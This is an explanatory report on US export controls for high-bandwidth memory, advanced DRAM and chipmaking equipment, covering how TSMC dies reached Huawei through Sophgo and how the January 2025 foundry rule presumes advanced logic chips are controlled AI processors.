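The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the controls for a larger product to cover any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside it. It also has control-list entries, marked ".z", for equipment that contains a controlled processor, but it chose not to extend them to equipment that merely contains HBM.

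The rules therefore treat memory sold separately more strictly than memory already installed in a chip. In December 2024, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China with at least as much memory as the H100, because the H20's computing performance was below the limits and the limits didn't cover memory. If a Chinese designer had tried to buy the HBM3 stacks separately, the sale would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS's argument is reasonable if computing power is a good measure of what a chip can do. It is much weaker for running language models, where memory bandwidth is often the constraint. The US government began to restrict whole chips by their memory bandwidth only in 2025.

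The second weakness is that buyers can remove HBM from a package after it is exported. BIS set no numerical threshold for "dominant function". A package might hold several expensive HBM stacks next to a cheap logic die that does a little processing. If the exporter classifies it as a weak processor, it can go to China without a license under 3A090. Someone there can then remove the stacks and use them in a better chip, as buyers have reportedly done.

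Selling the removed stacks would probably still be illegal, because they are separate HBM again and the license requirement covers transfers within China. But BIS would find it much harder to detect a sale between two Chinese companies than to check a shipment from South Korea. The December text does not require a minimum amount of computing power for each HBM stack in the package, a requirement that would have made the trick more expensive.

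### How BIS defined advanced DRAM

Stopping imports would achieve little in the long run if Chinese companies could buy everything they needed to make HBM themselves. Since 2022, BIS has required licenses for items going to Chinese plants that produce "advanced-node" chips, and has restricted the help Americans can give those plants. These controls apply to a memory plant if its DRAM counts as advanced.

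The 2022 definition covered DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on a chip, such as neighbouring lines. BIS found that a plant could fit much more memory without reducing this distance, by using more compact cells or stacking the dies. The definition did not cover HBM, even though it was the most important type of DRAM for AI.

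In December 2024, BIS replaced the half-pitch test with two others, and in January 2025 it changed both and added a third. A chip that meets any one of them is advanced DRAM:

| Test | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell | Less than 0.0019 µm² | Less than 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | More than 0.288 gigabits per mm² | More than 0.20 gigabits per mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | No test | More than 3,000 |

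(A square micrometre, µm², is a millionth of a square millimetre.)

The December figures came from an industry forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Its model gave a cell area of 0.00194 µm² for an 18-nanometre half-pitch. That equals 6 × 0.018², the area of a common DRAM layout in which each cell covers six squares, each one half-pitch wide. But the DRAM that factories sold as equivalent to 18 nanometres had larger cells and lower density than the model predicted. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the December definition therefore missed some of the plants it was supposed to cover. The January figures describe real products and brought those plants under the controls.

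The density test is particularly effective against HBM because it adds up the capacity of the whole stack but counts the footprint only once. An older DRAM die that holds 8 gigabits on 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.08 gigabits per square millimetre, well below the limit. A stack of eight such dies has a density of 0.64, more than three times the limit. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the definition by building HBM from older dies.

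A mistake in the December rule nearly made this test ineffective. The definition gave the limit in gigabits, but a note told companies to measure capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. Under the note, the eight-die stack in the example would have scored 0.08 instead of 0.64. Even a 24-gigabyte HBM3 stack on the same area would have scored 0.24, below the December limit of 0.288. BIS changed "gigabytes" to "gigabits" in January.

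BIS said little about the third test, except that it wanted to catch every DRAM chip it had intended to cover. One likely reason for the test is that a plant could make the dies and leave the stacking to another company. Each die on its own might pass the density test, as in the example. But a die for an HBM stack needs thousands of vertical connections for data, power and control signals, and ordinary DRAM does not, so counting the connections identifies an HBM die before it is stacked.

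### Controls on memory-making machines

BIS also added machines for several steps in making HBM and advanced DRAM:

| Entry | What the machine does | Main limits in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.4 | Etches the holes for through-silicon vias | Holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide; more than 7 micrometres per minute |
| 3B001.c.3 | Removes silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the vias | Can detect when to stop and correct for uneven wafers |
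| 3B001.d.18 | Deposits molybdenum or ruthenium for advanced memory | Metal source above 75°C; process gas containing hydrogen |
| 3B001.d.19 | Coats features in three-dimensional DRAM with an insulator | Depth more than 200 times width |
| 3B993.c.2 | Etches holes for the capacitors in DRAM cells | Depth more than 30 times width; openings narrower than 40 nanometres |
| 3B993.d.4 | Coats the capacitors with an insulator | Depth more than 50 times width |

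The first two entries cover equipment for making the vertical wiring that makes HBM possible. At the minimum speed in 3B001.c.4, a machine could etch a hole 50 micrometres deep and 5 micrometres wide in about seven minutes. The entry covers only machines whose etch depth varies by no more than 2 percent across the wafer. BIS chose these figures to cover machines that can produce advanced packages in large volumes and to exclude the slower or less precise equipment used in older processes.

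The other four concern the memory cells. A DRAM cell stores a bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. As cells get smaller, the manufacturer has to make the capacitor narrower and deeper, and coat it with a better insulator, so it can still hold enough charge. Without these machines, a company might still stack dies but would have trouble making good ones. BIS also added a control on software for designing complex packages with several chips.

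Equipment in the listed 3B001 entries needs a license for any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country. The definition of advanced DRAM affects how BIS reviews applications, because it can review them case by case if the plant does not make advanced chips and no other restriction on the buyer applies. Machines in 3B993 have many uses in ordinary chip plants, so instead of a nationwide requirement, BIS required licenses for sales to certain organisations on the Entity List, marked "Footnote 5". There were initially 16 of these organisations.

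One of the new foreign direct product rules for machines made abroad also depended on Footnote 5. It could apply even to a machine from a plant with no American equipment, if the machine contained a chip made with American tools. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip, so BIS told sellers to treat even a single integrated circuit as a red flag.

A company can get around a list of names by opening a new plant under a new name. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this rule to any facility in Macau or a D:5 country that produces advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the list. This made the corrected DRAM definition much more important, because a foreign toolmaker now had to ask what kind of memory its customer made, as well as who the customer was.

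A customer might also order machines for a building that makes ordinary DRAM, then carry the wafers next door for the advanced steps. One of the December red flags covers this. If a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins the building to one that makes advanced chips, BIS treats both as a single facility, unless it has issued an opinion confirming that the customer's production is not advanced.

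## How did chips made by TSMC reach Huawei?

Huawei's AI processors contained logic dies from Taiwan as well as memory from South Korea, even though the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The dies came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them from TSMC as if they were its own. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after a Canadian research firm took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside. By then TSMC had probably made two to three million of the dies.

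### Sophgo's orders

TSMC used to make Huawei's AI chips openly. Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019, with one die for AI calculations, another for input and output, and four HBM2E memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. US restrictions that Taiwan supported made the trade illegal in September 2020, according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

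The 2020 restrictions depended on the customer, so they covered even slow chips made for Huawei. TSMC could still make chips for other Chinese designers. Even after the October 2022 rule, it could make chips below the performance limits for designers that were not on the Entity List. Such a designer could get chips to Huawei despite both restrictions by hiding the final user and understating the chips' performance.

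According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. In a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that Sophgo ordered the chips as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The letter dates the deliveries to 2023 and 2024.

The same letter calls Sophgo a "front company", and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it a "shell entity" in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). These labels are a little misleading. Chinascope reports that Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment, and BIS itself describes Sophgo as an AI company. Checking new customers for empty offices and missing staff might expose a shell company, but an established chip designer has an obvious reason to order AI chips. Sophgo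 denied any link with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*.

### The discovery in October 2024

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to learn how they were made, found a die from TSMC in an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card built around the Ascend 910B processor. Earlier reports had said that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the 910B. TechInsights had not published its report when the news came out on October 22, and Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) relied on people who knew about the teardown.

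The news site The Information had already reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC responded on October 18 that it obeyed export laws and would take "prompt action" if it had reason to suspect a problem, according to the Taipei Times (2024). That month, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. By October 28 it had stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose chip was reportedly identical to the one in the 910B (TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024)).

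The public evidence for Sophgo's role comes largely from unnamed sources. The evidence that Huawei had TSMC dies is stronger. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained Ascend 910B and 910C processors, and that every one of them contained TSMC dies. (The 910C is a more powerful processor that combines two of the dies.)

Notebookcheck reported that a later teardown of a 910C also found TSMC silicon. TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that the company had since stopped making and selling it. SemiAnalysis had mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving wafers. The old die in the 910C is consistent with TSMC's account, but a teardown cannot rule out other deliveries.

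### Estimates of the number and value of the dies

CSIS published the lowest of the main estimates in March 2025. Its government sources said TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Tom's Hardware wrote that the CSIS report contained inaccuracies that led to wrong conclusions, but seemed correct about Huawei's stockpiling.

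Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, put the number higher, estimating that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei (The Japan Times, 2025). SemiAnalysis estimated more than 2.9 million, based on its own industry data.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei used Sophgo to buy about $500 million of wafers made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The letter from the House Select Committee on China repeats this figure but cites SemiAnalysis, so it is not separate confirmation.

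The two SemiAnalysis figures imply a price of about $172 per die ($500 million ÷ 2.9 million) and are at least consistent with each other. If a wafer cost an illustrative $10,000, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and each would have to provide 58 dies. A 12-inch wafer has about 86 times the area of the logic die in Nvidia's A100. A foundry loses some of that area at the edges and some dies to defects, so 58 is believable for a large AI chip.

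This was a small customer for TSMC. Even if all $500 million had come in 2024, it would have been less than 0.6 percent of TSMC's revenue that year, which was about $90 billion according to its annual report for 2025. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. The dies mattered far more to Huawei, which, according to SemiAnalysis, used them in most of its Ascend 910B and 910C processors.

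Sophgo may not have been the only intermediary. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports that CSIS wrote of "shell companies" in the plural. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

### Why the safeguards failed

To apply the US rules correctly, TSMC had to know who would end up with the chip and how powerful the finished product would be. It relied heavily on what the customer said about both.

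The Entity List was the main safeguard against supplying the wrong company. In October 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing advanced chips and applied a foreign direct product rule to them, so foundries outside the US needed a license to supply them. But Sophgo was not on the list when it placed its orders, and a list of names does little to stop an unlisted company from ordering on behalf of a listed one.

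The safeguard on performance was Red Flag 19, the October 2023 warning about products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that could not resolve the concern through its own enquiries was supposed to request an advisory opinion from BIS or apply for a license. The flag came too late for orders that TSMC had accepted earlier in 2023.

It also had a serious design problem. A foundry often delivers bare dies, which have no HBM attached. According to the House Select Committee on China, the dies that reached Huawei left TSMC unpackaged. An engineer could look in the design for the circuits that connect a die to HBM, but only if the customer's contract allowed it.

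Outside packaging also made it easy to stay under the transistor threshold. Suppose a designer orders a die with a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,500 and an area of 250 square millimetres. Entry 3A090 does not cover this die, because the lowest TPP in any of its tests is 1,600. A packaging company then combines two of the dies into one product with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 6.0 (3,000 ÷ 500). That product falls under 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful processors.

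If the dies had as many transistors per square millimetre as Nvidia's A100, each would contain about 16 billion, and the finished two-die product about 33 billion. Red Flag 19 would therefore not have applied to either. The foundry could have measured every die it shipped and found it legal, even though each was half of a controlled processor.

BIS described these weaknesses in January 2025 and wrote that the risk of a designer misrepresenting its chips was "not hypothetical". It was writing about foundries in general, so its explanation shows how an order like Sophgo's could get through, but not which gaps Sophgo used.

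TSMC may also have overlooked a familiar design. Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware. If TSMC's engineers had compared the two designs, they might have become suspicious even without Red Flag 19. That assumes they still had the old design and that TSMC's contracts allowed them to compare it with another customer's. Investigators have an obvious reason to ask about this, because overlooking a familiar design would put TSMC in a worse position than receiving a false data sheet for an unfamiliar chip.

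BIS concluded that the controls should depend more on facts that manufacturers could check themselves. A foundry knows its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology it uses for a chip. It can also determine the transistor count of a finished product by checking with the packaging company. BIS based the January 2025 foundry rule on these two facts, so a foundry no longer starts from the customer's claim about performance.

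### Sophgo on the Entity List

On January 15, 2025, together with the foundry rule, BIS announced it was adding 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. The announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), names Sophgo and describes some of the additions as AI companies "acting at the behest of Beijing" to help China make its own advanced chips.

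BIS did not mention Huawei or TSMC in the announcement or publicly accuse Sophgo of having supplied Huawei, and its stated reason was broader than the diversion of one die. The listing came almost three months after TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. In practice, it affected Sophgo's other suppliers, which now needed a license to send Sophgo any goods subject to US export rules, even chips well below the performance limits.

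### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025, Reuters cited two unnamed people in reporting that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. It was unclear how or when the matter would end (Cao's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025)). The next day, Taiwan's economics minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, defended TSMC, saying it obeys the law wherever it operates (Focus Taiwan's *Economics minister defends TSMC amid Huawei-linked fine report* (2025)).

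The $1 billion figure probably comes from the legal maximum. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, as TechSpot explains, and SemiAnalysis estimated the value of the wafers at $500 million. TSMC's profit on them would have been smaller, so the fine would be more than twice what TSMC had "profited", although SemiAnalysis described it as only twice.

BIS has settled for much less than the maximum before. According to Claims Journal (2025), the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for shipping drives worth more than $1.1 billion to Huawei, which was at most 27 percent of the drives' value. At the same rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million. This comparison is rough because a settlement also depends on how the company behaved and what it knew.

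A $1 billion penalty would be very large by the agency's recent standards. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in all of 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to its head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. In that July 2026 testimony to Congress, Kessler listed settlements with the toolmaker Applied Materials ($252 million), the design-software company Cadence ($95 million) and Bosch ($36 million). He did not list TSMC, although at a nomination hearing in February 2025 he had called the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern". Kessler also said that BIS investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, which may partly explain the delay.

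TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that its role in the supply chain limits what it knows about who uses the final products, and that foundries may be unable to verify the performance features that many export controls depend on. It says that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted company, and that it has cooperated with requests for information and documents since it notified the authorities in October 2024.

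In the report, TSMC does not claim that this would protect it from a penalty. It acknowledges that the authorities could find it in violation if a customer's product turned out to need a license that TSMC did not have. But it presents this as a business risk, and the only material legal proceeding it lists is a patent dispute.

By early December 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a settlement, a penalty or the end of the investigation. In August 2026, 22 months after TSMC notified the authorities, the House Select Committee on China still called the penalty "potential". Some publications have nevertheless treated it as already decided. SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion, and Notebookcheck wrote that it "got fined".

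## What did the January 2025 foundry rule require?

After January 31, 2025, a foundry that wanted to ship a modern logic chip had to assume the chip was a controlled AI processor. A data sheet from an unknown customer was no longer enough to overcome that assumption. The foundry needed either a statement from a designer that met US government criteria or a trusted packager's count showing that the finished product had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

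Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's announcement that it was "holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not being diverted". BIS also presented the rule as help for the industry, which had asked for clearer instructions on checking a chip's performance. It published the rule on January 16 and gave companies 15 days to comply. Companies could keep any exemptions BIS had granted in the previous year from license requirements imposed by individual notice, which suggests that some already faced similar restrictions.

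### The presumption

The rule applies to what BIS calls "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips that a foundry makes with a process at or below the 16/14-nanometre node, or with non-planar transistors. Node names no longer match any single dimension on the chip, so BIS refers companies to a chart in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap to decide which processes count. In a non-planar transistor, the part that carries the current stands up from the silicon like a fin instead of lying flat. The rule covers chips with these transistors whatever the node is called, so a foundry cannot avoid it by giving the process a larger number.

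This category is very broad. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, calls the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes "decade-old" and mentions smartphone, television and car chips among the products that the 2026 version of the rule threatens. The definition excludes memory chips because they are not logic chips.

A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful processors, and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The second presumption matters because 3A090.a does not cover a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) under 4,800 if the chip is for other uses. Without that presumption, a customer could have ordered a mid-sized AI chip and told the foundry that it was for games consoles.

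A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must meet all the license requirements for 3A090.a chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its February 2025 correction that the license requirement for these shipments was worldwide, so it applied to deliveries to Germany as well as China.

Only foundries and packaging companies have to apply the presumption. Designers and distributors that resell finished chips still classify them by performance. The presumption also does not apply to chips already in a computer that BIS controls under its own entry. BIS expected the rule to matter mainly when a foundry sent chips to a designer or a packaging company.

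### Three ways to overcome it

The foundry can treat the chip as uncontrolled if one of these companies vouches for it:

| Who vouches for the chip | What the company confirms | Condition on packaging |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | None |
| The foundry | The finished package is below the transistor limit | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries |
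| An approved packaging company | The finished package is below the transistor limit | The approved company packages the chip |

A designer that qualifies has the easiest path. If it gives the foundry a data sheet showing figures below the 3A090.a limits, the foundry can go ahead regardless of how many transistors the chip has. The packaging company can rely on the same data sheet when it ships the finished product.

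A designer that does not qualify, such as any company with its headquarters in China, needs a packager to vouch for its chip. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. BIS planned to raise it for packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), probably because ordinary chips gain transistors every year and a chip without HBM is less likely to be for AI. The limits in the text are:

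| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2029 and later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The figure for 2028 looks like a mistake. BIS set one higher limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and another for 2029 onwards, but none for 2028. Under a literal reading, a foundry could ship 33-billion-transistor chips in December 2027, would have to stop in January 2028, and could start again in January 2029.

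BIS made a more embarrassing error in the paragraph that restates the presumption. Its wording requires foundries to presume that a chip is controlled if its package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, but BIS's explanation of the rule makes clear that it meant more than 30 billion. BIS reprinted the whole entry in February to correct the license table but left this error in.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main American trade group for chip companies, found practical problems with the packaging conditions. A foundry needs a statement from the approved packaging company before it can ship the dies, but the company has not packaged anything by then. It can only vouch for the planned design, and may need technical details from the foundry to do so. The association also asked whether a subsidiary of an approved company counted as approved. This matters because BIS did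 not restrict where an approved company's plant can be, whereas a foundry that packages its own chips must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

### The two approved lists

BIS initially approved 33 chip designers. They include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell AI processors, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which design chips for their own data centres. The list also includes defence contractors such as Boeing, Raytheon and L3Harris. Most of the designers are American, but others include MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi from Japan, and Infineon, NXP and Nokia from Europe.

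The other list started with 24 packaging companies. It includes specialists such as ASE and Amkor, but also TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC, which both make and package chips. BIS therefore approved TSMC to vouch for transistor counts while the Commerce Department was reportedly still investigating how TSMC's dies had reached Huawei. Leaving out the world's largest foundry would have been hard, and TSMC could at least check the transistor counts itself.

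According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials looked at each company's compliance with export controls, its ownership, the location of its headquarters and the nature of its chip trade. They also considered whether it had long bought advanced chips and could guard against diversion. BIS first identified packaging companies that already worked on advanced logic chips and were outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then vetted each one using public and government information.

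Other companies can apply to join. A company is ineligible if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, because BIS thinks such a company could come under pressure to give foundries false information. The applicant must also have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so. The application has to include:

- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate ties with governments or armed forces
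- the advanced logic chips it expects to work on, with their performance, control-list codes and intended uses
- a description of its record-keeping and a signed promise to follow the rules
- its agreement to on-site inspections by US officials

The committee that manages the Entity List decides which applicants to approve. It weighs the applicant's record, its business relationships, and the export controls of its home country. A rejected company can apply again and does not face any new license requirement. An approved company has to report important changes, such as a new owner, and the committee can suspend or remove it.

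The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that a company that only tests chips could get onto the packaging list, because BIS's criteria mention testing. The association wrote that in practice only the company that assembles the package can confirm how many transistors are in it.

### Authorized designers

Many legitimate chip designers were not on the list in January 2025, and vetting all of them would have taken time, so BIS created a provisional status called "authorized designer." To qualify, a company had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which together cover most US allies. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent could be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the company had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

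BIS reasoned that companies in these places were less likely to lie to a foundry, because their governments shared the US interest in preventing diversion or had reasons to enforce the rules. It also said these companies accounted for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most foundry business could continue without licenses.

The rule originally required a company to apply for the approved list to have provisional status as an authorized designer after April 13, 2026. The company would lose that status 180 days after applying, even if its application was still pending. BIS later moved the April date to December 31, 2026, in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).

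### Vetting and quarterly reports

For each authorized designer, the foundry fills in a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. A "yes" indicates a possible problem, and the foundry must write down how it resolved the issue. If it cannot, the answer is a red flag, and the foundry must investigate further before going ahead with the order.

Some questions are about whether the company is real. They cover a missing website, an invalid address, an email address that does not use the company's domain, and public records that contradict the company's stated size. Others are about whether its name, address or senior engineers match an organisation on US government screening lists, and whether any company in its corporate family is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Finally, the foundry has to consider the deal itself, including whether the order is too large for the customer, whether the customer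 is paying more than the market price, and whether money is coming from an unrelated company in a third country.

These are sensible questions, but checking websites and addresses would catch only a careless front company, not an established designer such as Sophgo. The questions about shared staff, corporate ownership and unusual payments are more useful against a well-prepared intermediary, though the foundry needs reliable records to answer them.

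Every three months, the foundry sends BIS the form for each authorized designer, along with the designer's contact details and the names, model numbers and quantities of the chips the designer bought. The foundry must report chips that fall under 3A090.a or that it must presume do. Because the presumption initially covers every advanced logic chip, a cautious foundry would report all of an authorized designer's chips at these nodes, even those whose data sheets show low performance. Other parts of the same section mention only chips "classified under" 3A090.a, so the scope is not entirely clear.

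The regulation and BIS's introduction to it give different dates for the reports. The first report was due on May 31, 2025, but it covered sales from January 15 according to the regulation and from January 31 according to the introduction. Under the regulation, later reports are due 30 days after the end of each quarter, which is March 2 for the quarter ending January 31, but the introduction gives February 28.

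BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more license applications a year. It also expected 1,704 additional submissions, such as reports and requests to join the lists, which would take 385 hours in total. That averages less than 14 minutes each, which seems too short for a form that requires a foundry to look into a customer's owners and senior engineers.

The larger weakness was that the rule required the form and the reports only for authorized designers. Chinese designers could not get that status, so when a foundry cleared their chips through a transistor count, it did not have to complete the form or report the sale to BIS. BIS would therefore receive regular data on start-ups in Taiwan but none, under this rule, on the Chinese customers it was more worried about. The foundry still had to check the Entity List and follow up on other red flags.

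### Why BIS counted transistors

BIS chose the process node and the transistor count because manufacturers can check both, and both are related to performance. Arithmetic units are made of transistors, so a chip that does a lot of arithmetic needs a lot of transistors, and a newer node fits more of them into the same area.

Transistor count is only a rough measure of a chip's AI performance, because a transistor in a phone's camera circuits counts the same as one in an AI chip's arithmetic units. But a customer can misstate a chip's speed or purpose far more easily than its die size, because the foundry makes the die itself.

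BIS provides a simple formula for the count:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die.

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The packager adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package, leaving out memory dies and dies from older processes.

The formula gives a number close to the maximum transistor count, because real chips rarely use all the density available. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* describes a 5 nm phone chip with 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimetres, which is 78 percent of the theoretical maximum for the process. BIS's formula would therefore give about 15.1 billion (11.8 ÷ 0.78). If this overestimate is under the limit, nobody has to look at the design.

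In borderline cases, the company can use standard software to count the transistors in the layout file the foundry uses to make the chip. This is more accurate, but the customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the file. The Semiconductor Industry Association also pointed out that BIS had not said how to treat "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the manufacturing process produce an even surface. BIS's note refers to counting "active and passive" transistors, which leaves it unclear whether dummy transistors count.

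### How large a die reaches 30 billion

The machines that print circuits on silicon limit the size of a single die. According to WikiChip, current machines can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. AnandTech's *TSMC & Broadcom Develop 1,700 mm2 CoWoS Interposer* gives the same limit for TSMC. The logic die in Nvidia's A100, at 826 square millimetres, is close to this limit.

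WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells* gives the density of TSMC's 7 nm process as 91.2 million transistors per square millimetre for compact circuits and about 65 million for faster ones. The A100, with about 54 billion transistors, also averages about 65 million per square millimetre.

Transistor density for a 16 nm process is harder to find, but Cerebras's wafer-sized AI chip allows a rough estimate. The chip has 1.2 trillion transistors and was made by TSMC with a 16 nm process, according to *Transistor count*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The largest square that fits on a 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 45,000 square millimetres. If the chip is about that size, its density is about 27 million transistors per square millimetre.

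| Process | Transistors per mm² | Area needed for 30 billion | Transistors on the largest possible die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm, Cerebras chip | About 27 million | About 1,100 mm² | About 23 billion |
| 7 nm, fast circuits | 65 million | 462 mm² | 56 billion |
| 7 nm, compact circuits | 91.2 million | 329 mm² | 78 billion |
| 5 nm, Apple A14 | 134 million | 224 mm² | 115 billion |

Under current size limits, an ordinary 16 nm die therefore falls well short of 30 billion transistors. The Cerebras chip exceeds the size limit because it consists of many exposures side by side on one wafer. A die of the maximum size would need a density of 35 million transistors per square millimeter, about 30 percent more than Cerebras achieved. A denser process of the same generation might come close, but only with a very large die. At 7 nm, a die about half the size of the A100's can hold 30 billion.

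BIS still had a reason to include 16 nm chips, because a package can hold more than one die. Two 600-square-millimetre dies would together have about 32 billion transistors. That is why the rule's criteria cover the finished package and who assembled it.

### Three orders under the 2025 text

Suppose a US designer on the approved list orders a 5 nm laptop graphics chip with 40 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,500. The presumption applies because the node is below 16/14 nm. The designer's data sheet shows that the TPP is below 1,600, the lowest TPP threshold in any of the 3A090 tests for processors, so the foundry can ship the chip without a license, regardless of its transistor count. The foundry also does not have to fill in the vetting form or include the sale in a quarterly report.

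If the same company orders a data-centre processor with a TPP of 16,000, an accurate data sheet shows that the chip falls under 3A090.a. The foundry then needs a license or a license exception to ship it. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covers shipments to private companies for developing, producing or storing such chips, if the recipient is outside Macau and the D:5 countries and has no headquarters or ultimate parent there. For example, the foundry can use it to send the dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia. For 3A090.a chips, the January 2025 rule limited the exception to those from approved or authorized designers, so the lists of designers also affect shipments of controlled chips.

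The next order comes from a start-up in Taiwan that is not on the list. It wants a 7 nm AI chip with HBM, a die of 500 square millimetres and a TPP of 2,200. At 65 million transistors per square millimetre, the die has about 32.5 billion transistors, too many for the count to overcome the presumption. But the start-up has no Chinese parent and agrees to provide the information for BIS, which makes it an authorized designer. Its data sheet shows a performance density of 4.4 (2,200 ÷ 500), which overcomes the presumption because it is below the 5.92 that would put the chip in 3A090.a. The chip is still in 3A090.b, so the restrictions on weaker data-centre processors apply if the start-up wants to sell it in China.

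The foundry also has to complete the vetting form. If the start-up has twelve employees and orders thousands of wafers, the foundry must answer "yes" to the question about quantity and find an explanation, such as a contract with a large cloud company. If the foundry ships the chips in June 2025, it must include them in its report for May to July. If the start-up's ultimate parent were in Shanghai, the start-up would not be an authorized designer, and the foundry would need a license even to deliver the chips within Taiwan.

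Finally, a Chinese designer that is not on the Entity List orders a 7 nm phone chip with 15 billion transistors. The designer's data sheet does not count as proof of that number. However, the die is about 165 square millimetres, so even at the maximum density of 91.2 million transistors per square millimetre, the formula gives only 15 billion. If the foundry packages the chip in Taiwan, it can confirm this number and ship the finished product to Shenzhen without a license. It can also send the dies to an approved packaging company, which confirms the number instead. Neither option requires a vetting form or a report under the rule.

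The result changes if the designer wants the bare dies sent to its usual packaging company in China. A Chinese-owned company cannot join the approved list, so nobody can give the foundry an acceptable transistor count. The phone chip is therefore still presumed to be a 3A090.a chip, the category for powerful AI processors, and the foundry needs a license because the chip is going to a Chinese buyer. BIS would normally have refused that license under the policy of the time.

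Sophgo's order would have faced the same obstacle, since its dies reportedly left TSMC unpackaged. The final example changed the most in November 2026, when BIS reduced the options for designers in China and some other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### Harmless chips that the rule catches

As another example, suppose a Chinese company designs a 16 nm television chip of 100 square millimetres, with about 2.7 billion transistors. A packager would have to combine twelve of them to pass 30 billion. The foundry must still presume that the chip is an AI processor for data centres, and the designer must still use an acceptable packager.

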